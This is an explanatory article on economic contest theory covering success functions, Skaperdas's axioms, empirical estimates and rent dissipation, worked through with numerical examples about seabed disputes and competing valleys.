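# Contest models, rent dissipation and the paradox of power in races for future resources

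## What a contest is and where the theory came from

Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies *contests*, games in which each party spends resources to raise its chance of winning a prize, or its share of one, and does not get the spending back. Examples include wars, arms races, lawsuits, lobbying campaigns, strikes and competition for promotion inside a firm. The theory comes from two bodies of work that began separately, one on the pursuit of government favours and one on armed conflict. Gordon Tullock did most to start the first, and Jack Hirshleifer the second. Stergios Skaperdas has worked on the foundations common to both.

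### Two parties and no court

Suppose two countries claim the same stretch of seabed, worth 100 to each, and no court can divide it. Each can build patrol boats, and the more boats a country has relative to its rival, the more likely it is to win the seabed. The seabed is the *prize* (V), and the spending on boats is *effort* (x), which conflict economists often call guns or arming. A *contest success function* is a rule that turns the two efforts into chances of winning. In the simplest one, each country's chance equals its share of the total effort, as in a lottery where each unit of effort is a ticket, so a country with 60 percent of the boats has a 60 percent chance.

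A country's expected payoff is then its chance of winning times 100, minus what it spent on boats. It bears that cost whether it wins or loses, unlike a bidder in an ordinary auction, who pays only if they win.

The two countries would do better if neither built any boats, since each could then expect half of the value, 50, at no cost. But against an unarmed rival, a country that spends 1 takes everything and keeps a net 99. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of the field, rule out zero arming as a stable outcome for this reason. Each side would take advantage of an unarmed rival, and no higher authority can hold them to a promise not to arm.

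How much they spend instead depends on what each expects the other to spend. A party's *best response* is the effort that gives it the highest expected payoff against a given effort by its rival. The best response to an effort of 1 is 9, the best response to 9 is 21, and the best response to 21 is about 25. The sequence settles at 25, because the best response to 25 is 25. (The countries in the model choose at the same moment. The sequence is only a way to find the efforts that are best responses to each other.) Parties are in a *Nash equilibrium* when each one's effort is a best response to the efforts of the rest, so that none can gain by changing its effort alone. Here each country expects a net 25. If one of them cut its effort to 20, it would expect about 24.4, and if it raised it to 30, about 24.5. So each country spends 25 and has the same even chance it would have had with no boats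 at all.

A country has limited *resources* (R), and the steel and sailors that go into patrols cannot also go into fishing. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Hirshleifer describes two main ways of making a living. People can produce useful things and exchange them, or they can try to take a larger share of what someone else has produced. Economists call these *production* and *appropriation*, and they count defence against appropriation as appropriation too, because it adds nothing to output. Vilfredo Pareto had drawn the same distinction in 1906. Hirshleifer also liked the version of Mary Lease, an agrarian agitator of the 1890s, who said that Kansas farmers "should raise less corn and raise more hell". Hirshleifer's point was that appropriation is neither irrational nor exceptional, and that people pursue it, like production, as far as it benefits them.

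Some effort is both productive and aimed at beating rivals. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) define conflict as any interaction in which parties choose costly inputs that work against one another, whereas the inputs of ordinary production work together. They reserve the term *pure conflict* for cases in which the effort benefits no one outside the conflict. An employee who works harder to beat a colleague to a promotion is in a contest, but the firm benefits from the extra work. Research is harder to classify. Tullock considered three inventors who secretly pursue the same patent, each with a one-in-three chance of getting there first. They may duplicate one another's work and spend too much in total. Or each may hold back, since a one-in-three chance justifies investing only a third of what the patent is worth, and the work may then go too slowly. He concluded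 that either kind of waste was possible. Anyone who applies the theory to a technology race has to determine how much of the effort produces something useful and how much only offsets the effort of rivals.

### Chances, shares and the threat point

In the seabed example, the winner takes everything. In many real struggles, each side gets part of the prize. Economists often use the same mathematics for both, treating a 60 percent chance of the prize as 60 percent of the prize. This is safe if three conditions all hold.

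One condition is *risk neutrality*. A risk-neutral party cares only about the average outcome, so it is indifferent between an even chance of 100 and a certain 50. Most people are not risk-neutral when the stakes are large. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, note that risk-averse contestants prefer a share of the prize to the matching probability of winning all of it. The struggle must also destroy nothing. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the value of a seabed worth 100, an even chance of winning what remains is worth 40, while an agreed half is worth 50. Finally, half of the prize must be worth half as much as the whole, and often it isn't. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe two countries that fight over land. The winner of an all-out war may have more land than its people can work, and the loser too little, so both would expect to produce more if they divided the land. Half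 a canal, by contrast, is worth much less than half the value of the whole, so the parties may prefer to gamble.

When these conditions fail in a way that allows sharing, both parties can gain from a settlement, but they must agree on how to divide the prize. Neither will accept less than it could expect from fighting, which is called its *threat point*. In the seabed example, suppose that fighting would destroy a fifth of the seabed's value, leaving 80 out of 100, and that one country owns three quarters of the boats. That country can expect 60 from fighting, and its rival can expect 20. Any peaceful division therefore gives the stronger country between 60 and 80, so the balance of boats largely determines the split even if none are used.

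Hirshleifer argued that what a nation can achieve through diplomacy depends largely on what would happen in a war. Skaperdas and Vaidya recall that Egypt once threatened to bomb water works in upstream countries, especially Ethiopia, if they went ahead with irrigation projects on the Nile. The threat was part of a negotiation over water, whether or not Egypt would have carried it out.

### From Haavelmo to Skaperdas

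The first economist to model the choice between producing and appropriating was probably the Norwegian Trygve Haavelmo, in his 1954 book *A Study in the Theory of Economic Evolution*. Haavelmo wanted to know why some regions are so much richer than others. According to the University of Oslo's *Main research areas*, a summary of his work, he rejected easy explanations such as natural resources or skill and looked for a model in which large gaps emerge even though people behave in roughly the same way everywhere. Haavelmo later won a Nobel prize for his econometrics, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas judge that his work on appropriation had no discernible impact. Decades later, Moene (2012) continued this work in *Dissimilarities in Economic Evolution*, with a model of development in which people can grab as well as produce, and small initial differences in resources and institutions grow into big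 ones.

In 1954 Arnold Harberger estimated that monopoly costs the United States only 0.1 percent of national product. He counted the sales that never happen because the monopolist's price is too high, but not the monopolist's extra profit, since that money only moves from customers to owners. According to Charles Rowley's introduction to Tullock's *The Rent-Seeking Society* (2005), Tullock instinctively felt that the figure was too low and set out to learn why. Tullock's paper *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted by Springer in 2008) opens with the uniformly tiny costs that such studies had been reporting. He argued that a monopoly profit is a prize. If it is open to challenge, people will spend real resources to get it or to keep others from getting it, and that spending should be counted as part of the cost of monopoly.

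Theft shows the logic best. When a thief takes a wallet, the money changes hands but society has no less of it. The loss is the time and tools that many would-be thieves put into planning thefts, which, as Hillman and Long stress, they commit before anyone knows which of them will succeed. Tullock (1971), in *The Cost of Transfers*, extended the argument to charity, bargaining, government redistribution and war. Anne Krueger named the behaviour *rent seeking* in 1974, a rent being a privileged benefit that a competitive market would not provide. Tullock's 1980 article "Efficient Rent Seeking" modelled the idea as a game that others could solve. He later explained it as a lottery in which the players buy as many tickets as they like, someone draws one from a hat, and nobody gets a refund. He asked whether total spending on tickets equals the value of the prize, and in general it does not.

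The conflict models came later and owe more to the study of war. Hirshleifer named several forerunners, including Winston Bush and Lawrence Mayer, who in 1974 described an equilibrium among people who steal from one another, and Göran Skogh and Charles Stuart, who in 1982 modelled attack and defence together. Hirshleifer's *The analytics of continuing conflict* (1988) combined such ideas in one framework, in which individuals, groups or nations weigh producing a little more against appropriating a little more. One result was the "paradox of power": the poorer side tends to put a larger fraction of its resources into the struggle. Herschel Grossman developed models of the same trade-off from 1991 on, and in 1995 he and Minseong Kim separated the means of attack from the means of defence. Skaperdas studied parties whose contributions to production complement each other (1992), and later derived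 the common success functions from a short list of axioms (1996), which justified using them on grounds other than convenience.

Skaperdas still makes the complaint that Tullock began with. The April 2026 revision of his paper with Vaidya compares the costs of conflict with the losses that economics textbooks emphasize. Estimated losses run from 0.01 to 0.2 percent of GDP for trade restrictions and from 0.5 to about 2.5 percent for taxation. World military spending was about 2.3 percent of world GDP in 2023, not counting war damage. The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets gross spending against estimates of net loss, and some armies do keep the peace. It is still a persuasive argument that economists should not treat the costs of conflict as negligible.

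### A prize that is there and a prize that the parties make

The two traditions differ in where the prize comes from. In Tullock's model the prize already exists, like the seabed, and its size does not depend on what the contestants do. In Hirshleifer's model the contestants produce it themselves. For example, two valleys might each have 50 units of labour to divide between farming and guarding. The guards then determine who gets the combined harvest, which would be 100 if neither valley used any guards.

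Under the lottery rule, each valley again puts 25 into the struggle and ends up with 25, as in the seabed case, but for different reasons. The seabed claimant gives up a full unit for each unit of effort. A valley that moves one unit of labour from field to guard post shrinks the harvest by one but loses only half a unit itself, because the other half would have gone to its neighbour. The gain from a better chance is also halved, because the harvest left to fight over is 50 rather than 100. With two equal sides and the lottery rule, these two effects happen to cancel.

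They stop cancelling as soon as more parties arrive. Hausken (2005) compared the two models in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*. A newcomer to a fixed prize only adds another claimant, while a newcomer to the valleys brings labour as well as guards. With four claimants to the seabed, each spends 18.75 and expects a net 6.25. With four valleys, each puts 37.5 of its 50 units into guards and takes home 12.5. Crowding therefore hurts the parties more when the prize is fixed, even though each party in the valleys fights harder than before. Hausken advised being explicit about which model one is using, because conclusions from one may not carry over to the other.

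### Resources that do not exist yet

Future resources are the wealth, territory and space resources that better technology would open up, such as minerals on asteroids or the income of an economy far more productive than today's. An asteroid exists whatever the claimants do, while the income of a future economy depends on their actions. No one owns either yet, and no court has the power to name an owner, so present strength might decide who gets them. A party that is ahead when the resource comes within reach can take it first, keep others out, or bargain from a better threat point. Oil is the nearest precedent. Skaperdas and Vaidya write that the Caspian states still have no formula for dividing exploration rights, and seven governments contest parts of the South China Sea where the reserves are only suspected. Skaperdas and Vaidya also cite a finding by Francesco Caselli and colleagues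 that conflict is three times as likely when one of two countries has oil very near the border as when neither has any. Ships can reach the South China Sea today, but strength acquired now matters for an asteroid only if it lasts or compounds until someone can get there.

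## How relative strength becomes a share

The seabed and two-valley examples both used the lottery rule, under which twice the effort always gives odds of two to one, whether the sides have ten boats or ten thousand. This is a strong assumption, because in many struggles a double advantage is worth much more or much less than that. Economists therefore work with two broader success functions. In one, the shares depend on the ratio of the efforts, and in the other, they depend on the difference between them. The choice of function largely determines whether two rivals could ever both remain unarmed.

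### The ratio form

Tullock's 1980 model generalized the lottery by raising each effort to a power before comparing them. If the two parties spend x1 and x2, the share of party 1 is

p1 = x1^m / (x1^m + x2^m)

and party 2 gets the rest. This is the *ratio form*. The exponent m is the *decisiveness* of the contest, which says how strongly an advantage in effort raises the share. With m = 1 the formula is the lottery again. With m = 2, efforts of 100 and 50 count as 10,000 and 2,500, so the stronger side gets 80 percent.

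| Decisiveness (m) | Share of a side that spends 100 against 50 | Share of a side that spends 100 against 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.6% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 50.3% |
| 2 | 80.0% | 50.5% |
| 5 | 97.0% | 51.3% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 62.3% |
| no upper limit | 100% | 100% |

At m = 5 a double advantage nearly guarantees the prize, but a lead of 1 percent still adds very little to the chance of winning. As m grows without limit, the side with even the smallest lead takes everything. Economists call this limiting case the *all-pay auction*, since the highest bidder wins and every bidder pays. Hirshleifer (1989) pointed out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that the standard equations of military attrition, which Frederick Lanchester wrote during the First World War, also belong to this limiting case, because under them the stronger army is certain to win.

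Decisiveness also determines when an extra unit of effort adds the most to a party's share. If m is 1 or less, each unit adds less than the one before. If m is above 1, each unit adds more than the one before up to a turning point, and less after it. The party is always still behind its rival at that point. With m = 2, the turning point comes when the party's effort is about 58 percent of its rival's, which gives it a quarter of the prize.

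### The difference form

Hirshleifer had two complaints about this. One was that in war the great gain comes from moving from slightly weaker than the enemy to slightly stronger, so the curve ought to be steepest where the forces are equal. The other was that under the ratio form a side that makes no effort loses everything, however little its opponent spends. A country that surrenders can usually expect to keep something, because it costs the victor time and trouble to find and extract the spoils. He proposed a *difference form* that meets both complaints:

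p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k(x2 - x1)))

Here exp is the exponential function, and k, like m in the ratio form, sets how strongly differences in spending affect the shares. Hirshleifer called both "mass effect parameters". Economists also call this formula the logit form, and some models of AI development use it. With k = 0.04, a side that spends 100 against 50 gets 88 percent, and a side that spends nothing against 50 still gets 12 percent.

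The two rules give different results when both sides add the same amount of effort. If efforts rise from 100 and 50 to 1,000 and 950, the stronger side still gets 88 percent under the difference form with k = 0.04, because the gap is still 50. Under the ratio form with m = 2, its share falls from 80 to 53 percent. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, illustrates the difference with soldiers. If two fighters beat one with some probability, the difference form implies that 1,001 fighters beat 1,000 with the same probability, while the ratio form implies that 2,000 beat 1,000 with that probability. The first implication, at least, seems implausible, since one more soldier hardly matters in an army of a thousand.

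Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit struggles on an open, uniform battlefield, with full information and weapons that stay effective. He expected the difference form to fit struggles where there are refuges, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted.

### Skaperdas's axioms

In 1996 Skaperdas asked which success functions remain possible once one insists on a few reasonable requirements. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, lists five:

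- Any party that makes some effort has some chance of winning.
- More effort raises a party's own chance and lowers everyone else's.
- Only efforts count, and the identity of the parties does not, so if two parties swap efforts they swap chances.
- A contest among some of the parties does not depend on the efforts of parties outside it.
- If a party drops out, the chances of the others rise in proportion.

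The fourth requirement, *independence*, is the important one, and it works together with the fifth, *consistency*. Suppose three claimants to the seabed spend 60, 30 and 10, and have chances of 60, 30 and 10 percent. If the smallest spender drops out, the other two must have chances of two thirds and one third. The odds between them stay at two to one, so each pair of rivals can be studied without considering the other contestants.

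Skaperdas proved that only one kind of rule meets all five requirements. Each party's effort has an impact that grows with the effort, and the party's share is that impact divided by the total impact of all parties. The same formula extends both forms to any number of contestants. Either of two further axioms determines how impact depends on effort. If shares must stay the same when everyone's effort is multiplied by the same number, impact has to be a power of effort, which gives the ratio form. If shares must stay the same when the same amount is added to everyone's effort, impact has to be exponential in effort, which gives the difference form. *New contest success functions* (2014), a working paper, calls these axioms *scale invariance* and *translation invariance* and describes a family of rules that satisfy a mixture of them.

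Corchón objects that, under the difference form, the chances of winning change when spending is measured in cents rather than dollars. This happens only if k isn't converted too. A k of 0.04 for spending in dollars should become 0.0004 for spending in cents. Still, a value of k can't be interpreted without knowing the unit of effort, whereas an exponent of m = 2 in the ratio form means the same thing whether effort is measured in boats, dollars or engineers.

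His objection to consistency is harder to answer. A football league of three teams illustrates it. Team 1 always does better than team 2 when they meet, and team 2 always beats team 3. Team 3 either beats team 1 twice or loses to it twice, with equal probability. When team 3 wins those matches, team 1 drops so many points that team 2 takes the title, so team 1 wins the league half the time. Without team 3, team 1 wins every time, but consistency requires its chance to stay at one half. The problem does not arise with only two parties, but in a race among three or more, a party that cannot win may still decide who does.

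### Strength and luck

Another way to justify a success function is to explain where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose each side's performance depends on its effort and on luck, and the better performance wins. For example, one side's effort might be 100 and the other's 50.

When one side exerts 100 units of effort and the other 50, the weaker side can still win through luck. If luck multiplies effort, the weaker side wins when its luck is more than twice as good as its rival's. Only the ratio of efforts matters, which leads to the ratio form. A storm that disables some fraction of each fleet is luck of this sort. If luck is added to effort, the weaker side wins when its luck is better by more than 50 units. Only the gap between efforts matters in this case, which leads to the difference form. An example is mines that sink a few ships whatever the size of the fleet.

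The exact formulas depend on how luck is distributed. Daniel McFadden showed in 1974 that additive luck gives the difference form if it follows the extreme value distribution, which describes the largest of many random draws. Additive luck that follows a bell curve gives a very similar rule called the *probit*, which theorists avoid because it has no simple formula. Garfinkel and Skaperdas recount that the first derivation for multiplicative luck appeared in 1992 as an exercise in a textbook by Hirshleifer and John Riley, and covered only two parties and m = 1. Hao Jia later extended it to any m and any number of parties, and found that with more than two parties, independent multiplicative luck produces the ratio form only if it follows the inverse exponential distribution. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the ratio form is the difference form applied to the logarithms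 of the efforts.

Jia's work also relates decisiveness to luck, which plays a smaller part as m rises. As m approaches zero, the contest becomes a random draw in which effort has no effect. When no luck is left, it is an all-pay auction.

*Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) gives a more direct argument for research races, taken from work by Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe. Several firms compete to produce the best design. Each pays for independent trials, every trial yields a design of random quality, and the firm with the best one takes the market. Each trial is equally likely to produce the best design, so a firm that runs 60 of the 100 trials has a 60 percent chance of winning. This is the lottery rule, and it requires no special assumption about how quality is distributed. More trials also make the winning design better, so some of the effort is productive. The argument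 requires the trials to be independent. If firms learn from their early trials and improve their later ones, a firm that runs more trials should win more often than the lottery rule implies.

### Whether both sides can stay unarmed

Under the lottery rule, neither seabed country could safely stay unarmed, and the same is true at every value of m. The ratio form is undefined when both efforts are zero, so economists add the rule that two unarmed sides split the prize equally. A side that then spends one cent raises its share from half the prize to all of it, so both sides spending nothing is never an equilibrium.

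This jump is unavoidable under any rule that depends only on the ratio of efforts. Efforts of 100 and 50 give the same shares as efforts of 0.0002 and 0.0001, so the shares don't move toward an even split as both efforts approach zero. Hirshleifer considered this a crucial flaw, since countries do sometimes live side by side in peace.

Under the difference form, a small effort raises a side's share only slightly. When the two sides are equal, one more unit of effort raises a side's share by k/4. In Hirshleifer's example, k = 0.04 and the prize is V = 100, so the first unit adds one percentage point, which is worth 1, the same as the unit's cost. Further units add less. If neither side arms, each expects 50. A side that spends 10 against an unarmed rival gets a 59.9 percent share and nets 49.9, while one that spends 50 gets 88.1 percent and nets 38.1. Neither side can gain by arming alone,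 so mutual zero effort is a Nash equilibrium.

The example is exactly at the boundary, V = 4/k. For any smaller prize, the first unit of effort costs more than it brings in. Because the curve is steepest at equality, zero effort is then the best response to whatever the rival does, so peace does not require either side to trust the other.

Once V exceeds 4/k, the peace fails. Let the prize be 200 and keep k at 0.04. The first unit now brings in 2 and still costs 1. The best response to an unarmed rival is an effort of about 44, which gives a share of 85 percent and a net payoff of 127, compared with 100 under mutual disarmament. But the best response to 44 is 88, and the best response to 88 is 132. Against 132 it no longer pays to keep up, and the best response is to spend nothing, at which point the other side can cut back to 44 and the cycle starts again. No pair of fixed efforts is stable,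 so in equilibrium at least one party must choose its effort at random, which game theorists call a *mixed strategy*. (If one side values the prize much more than the other, there can be a stable outcome in which only that side arms.)

So a bigger prize can end a peace of this kind even if weapons and intentions stay the same. More decisive weapons can also end it. If k rises from 0.04 to 0.05, the largest prize compatible with peace falls from 100 to 80.

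Despite Hirshleifer's criticism, most later work uses the ratio form. Jia and colleagues say this is partly because the difference form leaves many standard models without an equilibrium in fixed efforts. But when a model based on the ratio form predicts that rivals will always arm, the prediction comes partly from the choice of formula.

### Defenders and draws

Equal efforts need not give equal chances. An army behind walls can usually hold off an equal army in the open, and in court it helps to have the truth on one's side. A simple change to the ratio form allows for this:

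p1 = a·x1^m / (a·x1^m + (1 - a)·x2^m)

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the share that party 1 gets when the efforts are equal. If party 1 is a defender with a = 2/3 and m = 1, the attacker must spend twice as much as the defender to have an even chance. If m = 2, the attacker needs to spend only about 1.4 times as much, so a fixed advantage counts for less in a more decisive contest. An unarmed defender still loses everything. This version drops the axiom that the parties' identities do not matter. Derek Clark and Christian Riis showed in 1998 that this version follows from the remaining axioms.

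Sometimes nobody wins. A battle may end in stalemate, or none of the firms in a patent race may find the invention. To allow for a draw, theorists add a constant s to the denominator:

p1 = x1^m / (s + x1^m + x2^m)

One can think of the constant s as the impact of a third contestant, Nature, who always makes the same effort and whose victory is a draw. With m = 1, s = 50 and efforts of 100 and 50, the stronger side has a 50 percent chance of winning, the weaker side has a 25 percent chance, and the chance of a draw is 25 percent. If both sides double their efforts, the chance of a draw falls to 14 percent. The constant also prevents a side's chance of winning from jumping when it makes a tiny effort against an opponent who makes none. If m = 1 and a draw leaves both sides with nothing, neither will make any effort for a prize worth less than s.

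### Estimates from battles and basketball

In 2006 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these functions. Rotte and Schmidt (2002) had come close to estimating one in *On the Production of Victory*, which used a probit model to study what decided battles between 1600 and 1973, with the ratio of forces as one factor among several. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas 2011) reports their finding that troop numbers stayed important throughout the period. Each extra unit in the force ratio added about 5 percentage points to the attacker's chance of victory, while better leadership added 45. The leadership figure may be biased because the historians who rated the commanders knew who had won, although other researchers have argued that the bias is not severe.

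Hwang estimated success functions from data on past wars. For 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe, measuring effort by the number of soldiers, he found a decisiveness of about 0.70. For 188 observations from the Second World War, he found about 3.42. At these values, an army twice as strong as its enemy would have won 62 percent of the time in the seventeenth century and 91 percent of the time in the 1940s. Modern war may be far more decisive, but part of the difference may come from measurement. The Second World War data use a ratio of *combat power*, a broader measure than a headcount. If headcounts are a poor guide to an army's real strength, the seventeenth-century estimate will understate how much strength mattered.

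Hwang also tested the two forms against each other by constructing a more general function with an extra parameter that equals 0 for the difference form and approaches 1 for the ratio form. For the seventeenth-century battles he estimated the parameter at 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, which is close to the ratio form and far from the difference form. However, the ratio form predicted only slightly more of the outcomes correctly, 67.6 percent compared with 65.4 percent for the difference form. He could not repeat the test for the Second World War because the data contain only ratios, which cannot be used to fit the difference form.

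Evidence from outside war favours a different form. Jia compared the ratio form, the difference form and the probit on results from American professional basketball, and the probit did best. He had to exclude many games in which the result affected the effort as well as the other way round. A team that leads by 20 points after three quarters rests its best players, and a team that has already secured its place in the standings, or lost all hope of one, may stop trying. Armies behave similarly when a battle is nearly won or lost, and this is hard to correct for in historical records. To avoid these problems, Mildenberger and Pietri (2018), in *How does size matter for military success?*, used data from a virtual world to compare four success functions, including the ratio and difference forms.

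The curves look so alike that they are hard to tell apart even with good data. Jia and Skaperdas cite a survey's conclusion that a reliable statistical test between the probit and difference forms would take an unrealistic amount of data. Decisiveness is easier to estimate, provided there are many similar contests to learn from. A race for an asteroid or a new technology may happen only once, so anyone who models it has to assume a value for m. Hwang's two estimates show how wide the plausible range is.

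## How much of the prize is spent on winning it

In the seabed example, two countries each spent 25 on patrol boats to compete for something worth 100, so together they spent half of the prize's value. Total spending divided by the prize's value is called *rent dissipation*. Early writers on rent seeking assumed that it was close to 100 percent. In Tullock's 1980 model it can be much lower, depending on the number of rivals and how decisive the contest is.

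### Tullock's equilibrium

Suppose n parties compete for a prize V that they all value equally, under the ratio form with decisiveness m. Let Y be the combined impact of party 1's rivals, which is the sum of their efforts after raising each to the power m. Party 1 then expects a net payoff of

V · x1^m / (x1^m + Y) - x1

The fraction is its share, p1. To find its best effort, one needs to know how much another unit of effort adds to that share. Differentiating p1 with respect to x1 gives m · p1 · (1 - p1) / x1. The extra unit is worth V times this amount, and it costs 1. At the best effort the gain equals the cost, so

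x1 = m · p1 · (1 - p1) · V

The product p1 · (1 - p1) is largest when p1 is one half. Parties therefore spend the most relative to the prize when they have an even chance of winning, and less when they are nearly certain to win or lose.

Since the parties are identical, one can look for an equilibrium in which they all spend the same amount. Each then has a share of 1/n, and its rivals together have (n - 1)/n. Substituting these into the rule gives the effort of each party:

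x = m(n - 1)V / n²

The n parties together spend n times as much, m(n - 1)V / n. Dividing by V gives a rent dissipation of m(n - 1)/n. For a prize of 100, the formulas give these results:

| Parties (n) | Decisiveness (m) | Effort of each | Total effort | Expected net payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 100 | 0 |

With ten parties instead of two, each spends less because its chance of winning is smaller, but total spending rises from 50 to 90. At m = 1, the total approaches the whole prize as more parties join. At m = 0.5, the total never exceeds half the prize, however many parties there are, because extra effort adds little to anyone's share.

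Greater decisiveness has a similar effect to more rivals. At m = 2, a lead in effort raises the chance of winning by more, so both parties spend more, but neither gains a lead. Each spends 50 for an even chance of winning 100, and on average would do just as well by staying out. Spending an amount in between would be worse, since a party that spent 25 against its rival's 50 would win only a fifth of the time and lose 5 on average.

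### When the formula gives more than the prize

At m = 3, the formula gives spending of 75 for each of two parties, or 150 in total for a prize of 100. Tullock took this possibility seriously and returned to it repeatedly during the 1980s, in notes such as "Back to the Bog". If rational people could spend more on a prize than it is worth, the social cost of contests might be larger than he had first suggested.

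But 75 each is not an equilibrium. *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) gives a short proof that, in every case of this kind, total spending in equilibrium cannot exceed the prize. Any party can spend nothing and get nothing, so no party expects a loss in equilibrium. The parties' expected payoffs add up to the prize minus total spending, so that difference cannot be negative.

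The formula fails because it is derived by comparing each effort only with slightly larger and smaller ones. Against a rival who spends 75, a party does a little better by spending 75 than by spending 70 or 80, but it still loses 25 on average and would do better to quit. If it quits, its rival can cut its effort to almost nothing, and the two end up in the same kind of cycle as under the difference form with a large prize. With n parties, this problem appears when m exceeds n/(n - 1), which is 2 for two parties and about 1.11 for ten.

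Michael Baye, Dan Kovenock and Casper de Vries solved the puzzle in 1994. They proved that for two parties and any finite m above 2 there is an equilibrium in mixed (random) strategies in which total spending equals the prize on average. Ewerhart (2014), in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*, worked out what these strategies look like. For a prize of 100 and m = 3, each party spends about 60 with probability 79 percent, about 14 with probability 14 percent, about 5 with probability 4 percent, and smaller amounts otherwise, for an average of 50.

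The amounts in between are bad choices. An effort of 35 is too small to have much chance against a rival who spends 60 and larger than necessary against one who spends 14, and it loses about 2 on average. Ewerhart calls this the cost of being "halfhearted".

So Tullock was partly right. In about 63 percent of contests, both parties choose the highest effort and together spend 120 on a prize of 100. When m is only slightly above 2, such overspending is nearly certain but small. Neither party expects a loss when it chooses its effort, and over many contests total spending comes to 100 percent of the value of the prizes. But if a race happens only once, there are no other contests to offset any overspending.

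In the all-pay auction, the highest effort always wins. Hillman and Samet (1987) show in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* that each of two parties should pick an amount between 0 and the full value of the prize, V, with every amount equally likely. For a prize of 100, each again spends 50 on average, and their total exceeds the prize half the time. With n parties, each spends V/n on average, so the expected total is always V. Two parties are therefore enough to use up the whole prize on average if the contest is decisive enough.

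### Unequal stakes

A prize is often worth more to one party than to another. Suppose that the seabed is worth 400 to a country with a large fishing fleet and 100 to its neighbour, and that m = 1. Call the two values V1 and V2. By the rule above, each country spends p1 · p2 times its own value, since each country's chance of losing is the other's chance of winning. Their efforts are therefore in the same proportion as their stakes. At m = 1 their chances are in the same proportion too, so p1 = V1/(V1 + V2) and p2 = V2/(V1 + V2). Adding the two efforts gives

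x1 + x2 = p1 · p2 · (V1 + V2) = V1V2 / (V1 + V2)

In the example, the countries' chances of winning are 80 and 20 percent. The first spends 64 and the second 16, for a total of 80, and their expected net payoffs are 256 and 4. If the seabed were worth 400 to both, they would spend 200 in total.

Total spending is always less than the smaller stake. Even if the seabed were worth a million to the first country, the two would spend just under 100 between them. The neighbour will not spend much on something it values at 100, and the first country needs only enough boats to outmatch a weak effort. *Where are the Rent Seekers?* (Hillman and Ursprung, 2016) reports a similar result for the all-pay auction, where only the two parties with the highest stakes compete and the expected total is no more than the lower of their two stakes.

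Unequal stakes also make the dissipation rate ambiguous. The 80 that the countries spend is 20 percent of the seabed's value to the first country and 80 percent of its value to the second. The first country wins four times out of five, so the seabed is worth 340 on average to the winner, and the countries dissipate about 24 percent of that.

A difference in skill also reduces spending. Cornes and Hartley consider two parties that value the prize equally but get different results from each unit of effort. If each of one side's boats is worth four of the other's and both value the prize at 100, their chances of winning are again 80 and 20 percent, but each side now spends 16. Together they spend 32 percent of the prize's value, compared with 50 percent if their boats were equally good.

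### The assumption that everything is spent

The first estimates of the cost of rent seeking did not use contest models. Hillman and Ursprung note that Tullock in 1967, Anne Krueger and Richard Posner all assumed complete dissipation, meaning that the parties together spend as much as the prize is worth. The argument was that, with free entry, an outsider can expect to gain by joining as long as total spending is below the value of the prize, so entry should continue until nothing is left to gain.

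The assumption was also convenient because, as Hillman and Samet point out, it let researchers infer the social cost from the value of the prize, without data on what each contestant had spent. Such data hardly exist because governments that hand out privileges have little reason to collect them. Researchers have had to use indirect signs instead, such as whether a capital city has more expensive restaurants and golf courses where lobbyists can meet officials.

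Entry is often far from free. Hillman and Samet mention special knowledge, connections and the advantages of incumbents, any of which can limit a contest to a few participants. Having only two equal parties, with m = 1, is enough to cut dissipation to half the prize. Unequal stakes reduce it further. Risk aversion does too, because a risk-averse party will spend less than a risk-neutral one for a chance of winning. Members of a group also have an incentive to let the others pay. For example, a steel producer gains from a tariff on imported steel even if its competitors financed all the lobbying.

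Cornes and Hartley reply that something must be keeping other rivals out, and that it may be costly too. Suppose that entering the contest costs 4, in legal fees or preparation, and that the prize is 100 with m = 1. Before paying the fee, each of n entrants expects a net payoff of 100/n². The fifth entrant just breaks even, because 100/25 = 4, while a sixth would lose money. The five spend 80 on the contest and 20 on fees, which uses up the whole prize. If entry instead costs 20, only two parties enter. They spend 50 on the contest and 40 on fees, which leaves 10 of the prize, although contest spending alone would suggest that 50 was left. Estimating dissipation from contest spending alone therefore understates it.

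Yet Tullock thought that actual spending was far too low to fit the theory. From 1972 on he observed that interest groups in the United States spent very little compared with the benefits they sought, a puzzle economists now call the *Tullock paradox*. His preferred explanation, according to Hillman and Ursprung, was that voters punish politicians for visible favours, so politicians have to hide them. He gave the example of a city that wants to reward its bus drivers. It cannot simply raise their pay, so it runs nearly empty buses on unprofitable routes, which increases the demand for drivers. The drivers gain only part of what taxpayers lose, and they will lobby only for the part they gain. This reduces rent seeking, but the city wastes fuel, buses and labour, so low dissipation does not imply low waste.

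*Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) uses the size of the prize to explain how much of it parties spend trying to win it. In the model, each additional unit of the prize is worth less to a party than the one before, while the cost of effort does not shrink in the same way. Suppose the value of a prize grows with the square root of its size and each unit of effort costs the same. A prize 100 times as large then attracts only ten times as much effort, so the fraction dissipated falls to a tenth of what it was. Parties may therefore spend more than the monetary value of a small prize but only a small fraction of the value of a very large one.

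The result depends on the parties valuing each additional gain less than the last. This is plausible for a person who already has enough money, but less so for a government that values each additional piece of territory because its rival would otherwise have it.

### Overspending in the laboratory

In laboratory contests, people usually spend more than the equilibrium amount. In a typical experiment, each participant receives tokens worth money and decides how many to bid for a prize. A computer draws a winner with probabilities that depend on the bids. Everyone loses the tokens they bid, and the group plays again, often for many rounds.

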